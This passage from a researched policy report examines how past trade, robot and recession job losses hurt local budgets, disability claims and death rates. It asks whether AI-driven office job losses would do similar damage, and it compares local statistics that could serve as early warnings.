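These are relative effects. Between 2000 and 2007, home values and local budgets grew even in the most exposed quarter of regions, but less than in the least exposed quarter. Property crime rose 2.7 percent in the most exposed quarter and fell 21.4 percent in the least exposed.

Excluding utility charges and pension funds, the revenue that local governments raised themselves fell by $48 per resident, close to the $44 fall in spending. With those items included, revenue fell by twice as much as spending, but Feler and Senses treat them with caution, partly because pension income moves with the stock market.

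Welfare and housing had the largest percentage cuts, but together they make up only about 4 percent of local spending. Education makes up about 45 percent, so its 0.9 percent cut was at least as large in dollars. Schools ended up with only about 0.2 more students per teacher. Police and fire budgets held steady, yet property crime rose, probably because more people were poor or out of work.

The regions that imports later hit were not already cutting their budgets in the 1980s, and if anything their spending was growing faster than elsewhere. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of “Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods”*, repeated the published analysis and found that the results generally held when they built the sample differently. The margins of error may still be too narrow, for the reasons Adão and colleagues gave. The budget data end in 2007, so they cannot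 show whether services recovered. Autor and colleagues found that income per head was still lower in exposed regions in 2019, which makes a full recovery of the tax base unlikely.

### Why services shrink as need grows

Nearly every state has to balance its operating budget, and most local governments face similar rules. When revenue falls in a downturn, they have to raise tax rates, use savings or cut spending, while the federal government can borrow.

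Local governments respond to lost revenue by raising effective tax rates, drawing on savings and cutting spending. Feler and Senses cite an estimate that officials offset about 60 percent of a change in house prices by adjusting the effective tax rate, often by delaying reductions in assessed values. Wang and colleagues found that governments facing more import competition had larger falls in cash and investments. Much of the cut in their spending was on fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. Residents may not notice a postponed repair for years, so public services can deteriorate well after revenue falls.

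Falling home values also hurt schools, because local revenue pays for about 36 percent of education spending and states pay for nearly all the rest. A district whose home values fall loses money that a richer district nearby keeps. State aid can close that gap, as it did in Texas, but most aid formulas depend on population and poverty rather than lost revenue. On average, aid to local governments did not change after the China shock. Aid fell where imports had also hit the rest of the state, which was common because exposed regions tended to be in the same states.

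States cut their support after automation too. In *Industrial automation and local public goods* (2025), Spreen, Wang and Yang found lower revenue and spending in places more exposed to automation. The cuts fell mainly on schools, mostly because of the drop in state support, and test scores fell. School budgets can stay low even after the economy improves. Jackson, Wigger and Xiong (2020) report that spending per pupil fell by about 7 percent in the Great Recession and was still lower after the recovery.

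An invented county shows how these losses add up. It has a budget of $100 million, with revenue divided roughly as in the average American locality. The example makes these assumptions:

- Property values fall by 10 percent, and the county raises its tax rate enough to recover 60 percent of the lost property tax.
- Sales and other local taxes fall by 5 percent, while fees and utility charges stay the same.
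- Existing services cost as much as before, and the county has no savings to use.
- In the last column, the state is also short of money and cuts its aid, so total outside aid falls by 3 percent.

| Revenue, in millions of dollars | Before | Only the county is hit | The whole state is hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax | 25.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Sales and other taxes | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Fees and utility charges | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
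| State and federal aid | 39.0 | 39.0 | 37.8 |
| **Total** | **100.0** | **98.7** | **97.5** |

At the old rate, the county would have lost $2.5 million in property tax. To limit that loss to $1 million, it has to raise the rate by about 7 percent, even though many homeowners now earn less. It still has to cut $1.3 million from services, or $2.5 million if the state is in trouble too. The larger sum would pay for 25 teachers at $100,000 each in salary and benefits. The shortfall grows if more residents need welfare or housing.

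### How much lost pay did federal benefits replace?

Autor, Dorn and Hanson's 2013 study *The China Syndrome* estimated that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised government benefits by about $58 a year per resident. Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid, account for about $18 of this and Social Security retirement benefits for $10, though both estimates are imprecise.

Social Security Disability Insurance payments, which support people whose health prevents them from working, rose by $8.40 per resident. Unemployment benefits rose by $3.42. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the program meant for workers who lost jobs to trade, rose by only 23 cents.

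For every ten people who lost work, about one more person received disability insurance. Unemployment benefits usually end within six months, but disability benefits often continue until retirement age, so disability insurance became a form of long-term support in regions with few jobs. Research on the Great Recession put the lifetime cost of an average new award, including Medicare, at about $233,500.

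Wages and salaries fell by $549 a year per working-age adult. The $58 increase in benefits is averaged over all residents, including children and retired people, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If two-thirds of residents are of working age, benefits rose by about $87 per working-age adult, or 16 percent of the lost pay. Much of the increase was medical care. In census data, cash from Social Security and welfare rose by only $17 per working-age adult, about 3 percent of the lost pay.

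Most of the $58 moves from taxpayers to recipients, so it is not a loss to the country as a whole. Autor and colleagues assume that raising a dollar of tax wastes about 40 cents by discouraging work and other activity, which would make the true cost about $23 per resident. The benefits go to individuals rather than local governments, so they help a county's budget only indirectly, when people spend them.

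### Why robots reduced disability claims

Robots had the opposite effect on disability insurance. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, El Cheikh Taha and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential application records from 557 commuting zones. Between 2004 and 2016, each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered applications by about 8 a year per 100,000 working-age residents. Applications fell most among people aged 55 to 64, whose employment rate rose.

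Applications may have fallen because robots took over heavy work that injures people, or because older workers still had jobs and so had less reason to apply. The timing fits the second explanation. Robots reduced employment early in the period but not after about 2010, and the drop in applications appears only when the data extend to 2015 or later. Altindag and colleagues warn that automation could have affected claims differently in earlier years, when it displaced more workers.

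They value the avoided applications at $3.4 billion a year in future disability and Medicare costs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion. The true uncertainty may be greater, because the car industry installed 81 percent of the new robots and the estimate therefore depends on what happened in very few industries.

AI is unlikely to prevent many injuries in offices, where few people do heavy work. If it displaced clerical workers who could not find other jobs, disability claims would probably rise, as they did after the China shock. *Automation and the Decline in Social Security Disability Insurance Applications*, by El Cheikh Taha, Nunley and colleagues, cites a Norwegian study that supports this. People in more routine occupations in 2003 were less likely to have a job by 2019, and more likely to have died or to receive a disability pension. But routine workers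 may differ from others in health or education, so automation may not explain the whole gap.

### What if office jobs disappear?

So far, AI has helped tax revenue in at least one exposed state. An analyst at California's Legislative Analyst's Office told CalMatters (2026) that stock-based pay at technology companies had given income tax receipts "a real boost", even though the state had little job growth. Strong receipts can therefore hide a weak job market. The money came from a relatively small number of employees, and California could lose revenue if AI shares fell, even without layoffs.

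Layoffs of well-paid office workers would reduce revenue within weeks in a state that relies on a graduated income tax, because employers withhold the tax from every paycheck. Falling property values can take years to reduce tax receipts. Under a graduated tax, one developer earning $200,000 also pays more than four factory workers earning $50,000 each pay combined.

Cities also depend on taxes from office buildings. New office leasing in Manhattan rose by 32 percent in 2025, according to the New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026), so there is no sign of a collapse in demand. The report models five scenarios through 2030, four of them based on work by Moody's Analytics. The baseline scenario, gradual adoption, has a 35 percent probability, which is a judgment, as are the probabilities of the other scenarios. The table compares the other four scenarios with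 this baseline.

| Scenario | Probability | Office jobs in 2030 | Total tax revenue through 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment collapses | 25% | −12,000 | −$9 billion |
| AI replaces many jobs | 20% | −30,500 | −$5.5 billion |
| AI raises productivity and pay | 15% | About the same | +$8 billion |
| Severe losses of office jobs | 5% | −145,000 | −$14 billion |

A collapse in AI investment would cost the city more revenue than widespread job replacement, even though it would leave the city with more office jobs in 2030. Wall Street profits would fall in a collapse, but under job replacement they would exceed the baseline and keep business tax revenue up while personal income tax revenue fell. Lost revenue is therefore a poor measure of the harm to workers.

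The projections cover taxes on income, sales and property transactions, which bring in about half of the city's tax revenue. They leave out the annual property tax, so they could understate the damage if offices emptied and lost value. The drop in property tax revenue would probably come late, because companies sign long leases. The city's main reserves hold $7.2 billion, about half of the shortfall in the worst scenario.

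Federal tax revenue depends even more on work. Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank* cites an estimate that about three-quarters of it comes from labor. Payroll tax alone provides about 36 percent and funds Social Security and disability insurance, so large job losses would reduce these programs' income while increasing claims.

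Even so, the federal budget could improve if AI sped up economic growth. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* starts from an official projection that federal debt will reach 175 percent of GDP in 2056. If AI added 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth and everyone's income rose in proportion, debt would be 39 points lower. If AI added a full point but displaced many workers and all the gains went to owners of capital, debt would be 49 points lower. Doubling the extra growth lowers debt by only 10 more points because the government taxes capital income at a rate more than 40 percent lower than income in general.

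Those results assume that the economy replaces the displaced workers' output and that Congress adds no new aid for them. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, are more cautious. They calculate that a very large rise in productivity could cut the deficit by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036, but more than half of that gain could disappear, partly because of support for displaced workers and lower taxes on capital income.

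A county that lost its insurance offices might see none of the gain from AI. It would lose the employees' spending and some demand for homes, while the profits could go to shareholders in other states. Only more state or federal aid would return some of that money to the county's budget, and such aid did not rise after the China shock.

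## Would job losses from AI do the same kind of damage?

By late 2026, AI had not caused mass layoffs in the United States, though it may have led employers to hire fewer young office workers. Much larger job losses could strain families and local budgets as factory closures did. The effect on death rates is harder to predict, though the best available estimates, taken at face value, imply that fewer people would die.

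### What the job figures show

*BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reported that unemployment fell to 4.03 percent in November 2026, its lowest level since January 2025. The number of jobs fell by 6,000, which Berger regards as ordinary monthly noise. The employment rate among people of prime working age stayed at 80.7 percent.

The strongest sign of an AI effect comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could speed up. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed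 groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people rather than fired more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Their employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it as an aid.

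The Budget Lab at Yale, using a monthly government survey of households, has found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that an analysis in October 2026 again found no clear link. The Yale and Stanford results can both be right, because workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 percent of the Stanford lab's payroll sample, so even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the total. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall.

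The findings of Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, are harder to reconcile with Stanford's. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether they compared it with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two points higher when they included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, but it still showed no significant rise. However, good first jobs can decline without raising unemployment, because a graduate who hoped to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed.

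### Is AI the cause?

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT was spreading, and could have slowed hiring in the same occupations. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could explain the falling share of junior hires in AI-exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations, along with education. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth.

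| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points (borderline) |
| All three | −8.0 points (not significant) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Remote work explains little of it, even by Lambert and Schindler's own measure.

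Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, which could mean that young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly replaces the textbook knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts against a general slump for graduates as the explanation. With all three adjustments, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the data are consistent with a large effect or none.

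Data from Denmark is evidence against AI as the cause. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern there, but changes in a firm's employment were unrelated to whether it encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, the firms that encouraged its use should have cut junior jobs the most. In the United States, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger did find that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that did not. Both comparisons are imperfect, because firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways and employees may use it without encouragement. AI has probably contributed to the decline in entry-level hiring, but nobody has established by how much.

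### Harm from jobs never offered

The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

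An employer can shrink a lot without laying anyone off. If 5 percent of the staff in an office of 1,000 leave each year and the employer replaces only half of those who leave, about 776 people will remain after ten years.

Nobody in that office has been displaced, but the region could still suffer slow social damage. More than half of the long-run fall in factory employment after the China shock came from young people who never took factory jobs. The regional estimates for marriage, deaths and voting cover those people too, so the estimates already include some of the harm from jobs that were never offered.

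The harm to each person is less clear. The laid-off Pennsylvania men whose death rates rose had held their jobs for years and had built their lives around the pay. A 22-year-old has less to lose at once, but may earn less for a whole career. The Texas teenagers who avoided most of the damage from the China shock did so by staying in school and training for other work. Today's graduates have already finished college, and many of the jobs they trained for are exposed to AI.

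### The case for less damage

The Economic Innovation Group argues that AI threatens the kinds of workers and places that came through the China shock well. It compares workers whose industries faced the steepest rise in imports with workers who could do at least half of their tasks faster with AI.

| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | At least half of tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% |
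| High school diploma or less | More than half | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |

Workers exposed to imports had less schooling than the average worker of their time, while workers exposed to AI have more than the average worker today. The general rise in Americans' education since the early 1990s therefore does not explain the difference between the two groups.

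Better-paid workers recovered faster from both the China shock and the Great Recession. The people who had earned the most before the recession were the least likely to be out of work in 2015.

The group also argues that job losses from AI would be less geographically concentrated than those from imports. Even outside recessions, layoffs and business closures end roughly 30 million American jobs a year, and most of those workers find other jobs. A few million more losses would be a small addition if they were spread evenly. The ten zones most exposed to AI have 1.2 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to imports had 5.8 times the average. If AI weakened the whole economy, the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates, but it could do little for a few factory towns while the rest of the country was doing well.

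### The case for concentrated losses

*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from Digital Planet at Tufts University, forecasts that job losses from AI will be especially heavy in particular places. Its median forecast is that 9.3 million jobs, about 6 percent of those examined, could disappear within two to five years, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million. San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco and Seattle would lose some of the largest shares of their jobs, and university cities such as Boulder and Ann Arbor also rank high. The District of Columbia would lose 11.3 percent, nearly twice the national figure.

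The national total depends heavily on assumptions. Digital Planet started from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and assumed that the most vulnerable tasks are already 25 percent automated. It then moved every task the same distance along an S-shaped growth curve, so a task that is 1 percent automated today becomes 60 percent automated, and one at 10 percent reaches 94 percent. It converted those figures into job losses using the past relationship between changes in an occupation's tasks and its employment. The distance along the curve does not correspond to a set number of years, so "two to five years" is a judgment. The forecast also leaves out any new jobs that AI creates.

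Part of the disagreement about geography comes from how each side measures exposure. The Economic Innovation Group measures exposure to the China shock by import growth, which was zero for 82 percent of workers. It measures exposure to AI by tasks, and regions look alike on this measure because nearly every job has some tasks that AI could speed up. Suppose AI could speed up 40 percent of tasks in an average region and 48 percent in a technology region, a ratio of 1.2. If only the most exposed jobs disappear, and the technology region has twice as many of them, it will still lose twice as many jobs.

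Even so, the losses would be far less concentrated than those from Chinese imports. If they were equally concentrated, a city with 5.8 times the national average loss would lose about 36 percent of its jobs. Digital Planet expects even the most vulnerable industry, information, to lose only 18 percent.

### Speed, scale and places to go

David Autor, who helped establish how much damage the China shock did, contrasts it with AI. In remarks quoted by MIT, he says American firms experienced Chinese trade as "a pure negative competitive shock" because rivals suddenly charged much less. AI could raise firms' productivity and lower their prices, which makes it attractive to business but potentially more disruptive to workers. An insurer may profit from replacing its claims staff with AI, whereas a furniture company lost along with its employees when imports arrived.

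Lower prices could also create jobs if customers bought much more. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, is optimistic for a similar reason. He argues that cheap Chinese parts made American manufacturers more productive and that their real output rose by 50 percent between 2001 and 2024, according to *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026). But factory towns lost jobs during those years, so higher output doesn't guarantee jobs. Robots are a closer precedent for AI. They also made firms more productive, but they reduced employment and raised death rates in the regions most exposed to them.

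AI could replace workers faster than Chinese imports did. The Economic Innovation Group concedes that displacing an office worker might take little more than installing an AI agent, but it expects the time needed to build data centers to slow displacement. A gradual shock would give people more time to change plans, but it would not necessarily prevent lasting harm, since the losses from Chinese imports also built up over more than a decade.

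The scale could also be larger. Digital Planet's lowest forecast, 2.7 million jobs lost, exceeds the 1 to 2 million usually attributed to the China shock. Its median forecast would add 6 percent a year to ordinary job losses if the cuts took five years, or 16 percent if they took two. These percentages could understate the harm, because ordinary job losses are usually easier to recover from. When one accounting firm closes, others are usually still hiring accountants. If AI reduced the need for accountants everywhere, those jobs would be scarce too.

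Interest-rate cuts would help less with that problem. They encourage spending, which can create jobs, but they do not restore jobs that AI does more cheaply. The Federal Reserve also has little reason to cut rates when unemployment is about 4 percent, even if white-collar employment has fallen by 700,000. Monetary policy is therefore more likely to protect the number of jobs than their quality. Jobs eventually returned to many of the regions hit by imports, but former factory workers filled few of them.

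The lack of unaffected places weakens one of the best arguments for optimism, which is that educated regions recovered better from the China shock. They did so largely because people moved to places where employers still wanted their skills. If AI cuts office hiring in every city, an analyst gains little by moving from Boston to Denver.

Changing occupations may not help much either. Digital Planet classes 38 percent of American workers as safe from AI, but they hold the country's lowest-paid jobs. AI therefore seems less likely than imports to ruin particular towns, but it could lower the pay and prospects of educated workers across the country.

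### Would more people die?

The estimates that Finkelstein and colleagues drew from the Great Recession allow a rough prediction. If *m* is the share of lost jobs that are in manufacturing, then for each one-point fall in the employment rate:

Change in mortality = 1.4% × *m* − 1.1% × (1 − *m*)

As in a recession, mortality rises only if manufacturing accounts for more than about 44 percent of the losses.

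AI job losses would fall far short of that share. Digital Planet expects 534,000 of the 9.3 million lost jobs, about 6 percent, to be in manufacturing. At that level, the formula gives a fall in mortality of about 1 percent for each percentage point of employment lost. Statistical error is unlikely to reverse this result. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of factory losses runs from about 0.6 to 2.2 percent, which would put the threshold between 64 and 34 percent.

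Suppose 60 percent of adults have jobs and 6 percent of those jobs disappear for good. The employment rate would fall by 3.6 points, and the formula predicts that mortality would fall by about 3.5 percent. The United States has roughly 3 million deaths a year, so this would mean about 100,000 fewer deaths a year, which is a reason to doubt the formula.

Recessions save some lives, but job losses from AI might not do the same if the slump itself saves those lives, perhaps through cleaner air or less traffic. The Economic Innovation Group expects any large job losses from AI to come with rapid economic growth, so factories and roads could be as busy as before. Without the 1.1 percent benefit, even a small share of factory losses would raise mortality slightly.

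Manufacturing may not matter in itself. The damage may come from losing job rent, which is the pay a worker gets above what they could earn elsewhere. This is still speculation, but if it is right, losing a well-paid office job could do similar harm. An analyst who earns $90,000 and can find only a $55,000 job loses $35,000 a year, while a waiter who moves to a similar restaurant loses almost nothing.

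The table applies the same formula to Digital Planet's forecast, but treats progressively more of the lost jobs as if they were factory jobs.

| Industries treated like manufacturing | Share of lost jobs | Change in mortality per point of employment |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing alone | 6% | −1.0% |
| Plus information, finance, professional services and company management | 45% | About zero |
| Plus education and government | 65% | +0.5% |

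These groupings are only an illustration. Not every job in a bank has a large job rent, and Digital Planet expects losses in finance to fall more heavily on lower-paid roles. The 1.1 percent figure is also an average that includes office jobs lost in the recession. If losing those jobs was harmful, losing the other jobs must have saved more lives than the average suggests. Still, the table shows that the formula can predict either a fall or a rise in deaths, depending on an untested explanation.

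The recession estimates may also understate the harm from permanent losses. Many of the jobs lost between 2007 and 2009 came back, so laid-off office workers could often return to similar work. Well-paid workers could often do the same after the China shock. Their old jobs paid little more than their next best option because other employers wanted the same skills. If AI reduced demand for those skills everywhere, the next best job would pay less, and they would lose more by being laid off. Past recoveries among educated workers would then be a poor guide to how AI job losses would affect their incomes and health.

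## Which indicators would give early warning?

A drop in hiring of young workers would probably be the earliest sign of damage from AI, but county hiring figures arrive about nine months late. County unemployment figures come out within five weeks, but they leave out people who have stopped looking for work. Deaths, marriages and births change too late to serve as warnings, and in a single county they also vary a lot by chance.

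No available statistic meets all five criteria for a useful leading indicator of social damage from AI job displacement. It would have to change before the harm it is supposed to predict, be available for small areas, be published quickly and raise few false alarms. Officials should also be able to link a change to a cause, since a town that loses jobs to federal budget cuts needs different help from one that loses them to AI.

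### How the candidates compare

Each delay in the table runs from the end of the period that the figures describe. The lead times are judgments based on the order of events after past job losses.

| Indicator | Publication delay | Smallest area | Likely lead over wider harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring of young workers | About 9 months | County | Possibly years |
| Employment rate, ages 25–54 (census survey) | About 9 months after the year ends | 65,000 residents | Up to a few years |
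| Job-to-job moves | About a year | Metropolitan area | Unknown |
| Unemployment rate | 4–5 weeks | County, or city of 25,000 | Up to a few years, mainly for layoffs |
| Unemployment claims | Weekly figures | State; county in some states | Up to a few years, for layoffs only |
| Disability benefits | About 8 months after the year ends | County | Little |
| Loan delinquency | 6 weeks nationally, 3 months for counties | County | Months |
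| Home values (census survey) | About 9 months after the year ends | 65,000 residents | A year or more before property tax falls |
| Tax receipts | None for the government that collects them | State or local government | Short for income and sales tax, none for property tax |
| Overdose emergencies | Almost none in some places | Census tract | None, but earlier than death counts |
| Overdose deaths | 6 months | County with at least 10 deaths | None |
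| Deaths from all causes | 11–12 months after the year ends (final figures) | County | None |
| Marriages and births (census survey) | About 9 months after the year ends | 65,000 residents | None |

The fastest county figures are the unemployment estimates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Local Area Unemployment Statistics*, which cover more than 7,500 areas. The bureau's monthly survey reaches about 60,000 households nationwide and none in some counties, too few to measure most of these areas directly, so it builds county estimates partly from payroll records and unemployment claims. The estimates are not broken down by age, and a fall in hiring limited to people in their early twenties would barely change the total.

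Unemployment claims are faster still. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims Data* cover only the nation and the states, but some states publish more detail. The Texas Workforce Commission's *Unemployment Data* include weekly claims by county, and the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Initial and Continued Claims by County and Industry* would let an official distinguish layoffs at insurers from layoffs at warehouses. Claims measure layoffs well, but they are a poor measure of reduced hiring because a graduate who has never held a job usually cannot file a claim. So far, AI seems to have reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs, so claims could stay low while the damage builds.

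The employment rate is a better guide to lasting harm. César Barreto of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that when trade or technology hits a region, people moving into and out of work account for most of the change in employment, and moves between industries and regions account for much less. Limiting the rate to ages 25 to 54 leaves out most students and retired people. The local figures come from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly household survey, which also covers home values, marriages and births. It gives one-year results only for areas with at least 65,000 people. For smaller places, researchers usually have to use five-year averages, which show a drop in the latest year at only a fifth of its true size.

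### Hiring and job changes

Young workers' employment may give early warning because employers can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* argues that particular groups of workers can be a leading indicator for the whole economy. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the gap in young people's employment opened only after 2022, too recently to show whether wider losses follow.

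The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI)* count hires by age in each county. The newest figures are typically three quarters old when released, according to the bureau's *National QWI (NQWI) Data*. The data also have two gaps that matter for AI. Users can break hires down by age or education but not both, so they cannot pick out young graduates. The data also classify jobs by industry rather than occupation, so an insurer's programmers and cleaners appear together. In small counties, the bureau withholds or distorts some figures to protect privacy.

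Moves from one job to another would also be useful to track because they can show whether workers are moving up to better-paid work, which the unemployment rate does not measure. Petrova and colleagues found that robots reduced workers' chances of making such moves. The Census Bureau (2024) publishes figures on job moves, including how much pay changes with each one, but only for metropolitan areas and larger. The figures also lag by about a year. The Census Bureau's *National J2J Rates* (2026), from the release for the second quarter of 2026, end in the second quarter of 2025.

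### Money troubles and health

People usually miss loan payments after they lose income, so delinquency is more likely to confirm job losses than to predict them. KSL's *US household credit troubles ticked up at end of 2025* reported that mortgage delinquencies had risen especially in low-income areas with worsening labor markets. Late payments could still give some warning of forced home sales and falling property values.

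The type of loan matters because total delinquency can fall while mortgage delinquency rises. According to the New York Fed (2026), the share of mortgage debt becoming at least 90 days late rose from 1.29 to 1.52 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The share for all debt fell from 2.91 to 2.57 percent, mainly because the share for student loans dropped from 12.88 to 7.83 percent.

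The New York Fed does not release these figures below the state level. The Urban Institute (2025) fills part of the gap with county estimates from a 4 percent sample of credit records. A sample that size would include about 4,000 people in a county with 100,000 borrowers. The institute published its August 2025 figures in November 2025.

The number of people receiving disability benefits responds slowly to job losses. The Social Security Administration's *OASDI Beneficiaries by State and County, 2025* (2026), published in August, counts everyone receiving benefits, including people who qualified decades ago. If a county has 5,000 recipients and 300 new ones a year, a 10 percent jump in new awards raises the total by only 30 people, or 0.6 percent. Applications would reveal the change sooner, but Altindag and colleagues needed confidential records to study them.

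Home values and tax receipts give some warning of cuts to schools and other services. But income tax receipts can mislead, as they did in California, where revenue rose despite weak job growth.

A rise in overdose deaths takes longer to show up in county data than the six-month delay suggests. The CDC updates its *Provisional County-Level Drug Overdose Death Counts* quarterly, and each figure is a total for the previous 12 months. Suppose deaths in a county double in January from one a month to two. The total for the year ending in January rises only from 12 to 13, and the CDC publishes it in July at the earliest. The total does not reach 24 until December, and that figure comes out the following summer. Early counts are also too low because some death investigations are unfinished. The CDC's *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts* for states and the nation has a delay of about four months,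 although some states take longer.

The CDC does not publish county death counts between 1 and 9. A county with 50,000 adults and the same overdose rate as the comparison counties in the car-plant study would have about six overdose deaths a year. Deaths could rise by half, to about nine, and the count would still not be published.

Ambulance and emergency-room records are quicker and more detailed. *Fentanyl's Deadly Footprint*, a review of ways to predict overdose hotspots, describes a study that mapped ambulance calls for suspected overdoses by census tract. It also describes a study of Virginia emergency rooms that found persistent hotspots in several southwestern counties between 2016 and 2021. A persistent hotspot marks a place that already has a serious problem, but not necessarily one that is getting worse. A sudden increase in calls may only mean that a stronger drug has arrived.

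### When the figures stop or mislead

Local data series sometimes stop or arrive late. In November 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended Colorado's county employment and wage data after changes to the state's unemployment insurance system made the data less reliable. The Alabama Department of Labor's *Publication Release Schedule* lists no local unemployment data for October 2025 because of the federal shutdown, and September's figures did not come out until December 5. A warning system that relies on one series could fail when officials need it.

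Complete data can mislead too, because they can show job losses without showing the cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *County Employment and Wages* (2026) draws on employers' payroll records and appears about five months after each quarter. In the year to March 2026, employment in Washington, DC, fell by 4.5 percent, tied for the steepest drop among the 376 largest counties. About three-quarters of the lost jobs were in government, but the drop might look like the start of AI job losses because Digital Planet had named Washington as one of the places most at risk. In neighboring Arlington, where employment fell just as steeply, the largest losses were in professional and business services. Those could reflect AI, cuts to federal contracts or both, and the payroll data cannot separate them.

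Pay is even more erratic. Average weekly wages in San Francisco fell by 9.6 percent over the same year while employment rose by 2 percent. In St. Tammany, Louisiana, wages jumped by 23.4 percent, mostly because of a huge increase in natural resources and mining. A few large bonuses or stock payouts can cause such swings.

FedScoop's *AI Will Have a Major Impact on Labor Markets* (2025), an opinion article, argues that federal statistics usually describe the past, sometimes years late and only for the whole nation. It calls for a new institute to produce regional forecasts. The criticism is fair for data on hiring and deaths but exaggerated for unemployment data. The forecasts would need testing, because a quick but unreliable warning could send aid to the wrong places.

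### Has anyone tested these warnings?

Few studies seem to have tested whether such series predicted a region's later decline. Most of the evidence comes from studies that looked back with complete data, which is easier than spotting trouble as it begins. In Finkelstein and colleagues' data, deaths rose along with job losses after NAFTA, so falling employment gave little warning of the first extra deaths. It did warn of the much larger number that followed as job losses continued.

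The car-plant closures gave a clearer warning because companies announced them before any statistic in the table would have moved. Employers rarely announce that they will stop replacing junior staff, so a slow decline in hiring would come without that warning.

Researchers have done more to test forecasts of overdose deaths. *Small Area Forecasting of Opioid-Related Mortality* used Massachusetts death records from 2005 to 2019 to predict deaths one year ahead in 537 ZIP code areas, and examined whether local social and economic data improved the predictions. This is the right kind of test because it compares each forecast with deaths that were not used to fit the model. A similar test for factory towns would check whether hiring data available in 2001, for example, could have predicted which places had the most deaths in 2008.

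Forecasts for very small areas can fail badly. *Area-specific autoencoder spatiotemporal graph neural networks for opioid overdose death prediction* reports an average error of about 163 percent for ZIP code areas in Ohio, on a measure that cannot exceed 200 percent. Much of the problem is that these areas have so few deaths. A forecast of three deaths when four people die is off by 25 percent.

### Why one county is too small

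Even if nothing changes in a county, its number of deaths varies from year to year. When deaths occur independently at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the yearly count, which measures its typical distance from the average, is:

Standard deviation ≈ √(expected number of deaths)

A county with 100,000 working-age adults would have 12 opioid deaths in an average year at the rate Venkataramani and colleagues found in counties whose car plants stayed open. The standard deviation is √12, or about 3.5. Officials might raise an alarm when deaths exceed the average by two standard deviations, which means 19 or more deaths in a year.

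Now suppose the car plant closes and annual opioid deaths rise by 8.6 over the next five years, as in the study. For simplicity, we assume the increase is steady.

| Year after closure | Expected deaths | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No closure | 12.0 | 4% |
| 1 | 13.7 | 10% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 21% |
| 3 | 17.2 | 36% |
| 4 | 18.9 | 52% |
| 5 | 20.6 | 67% |

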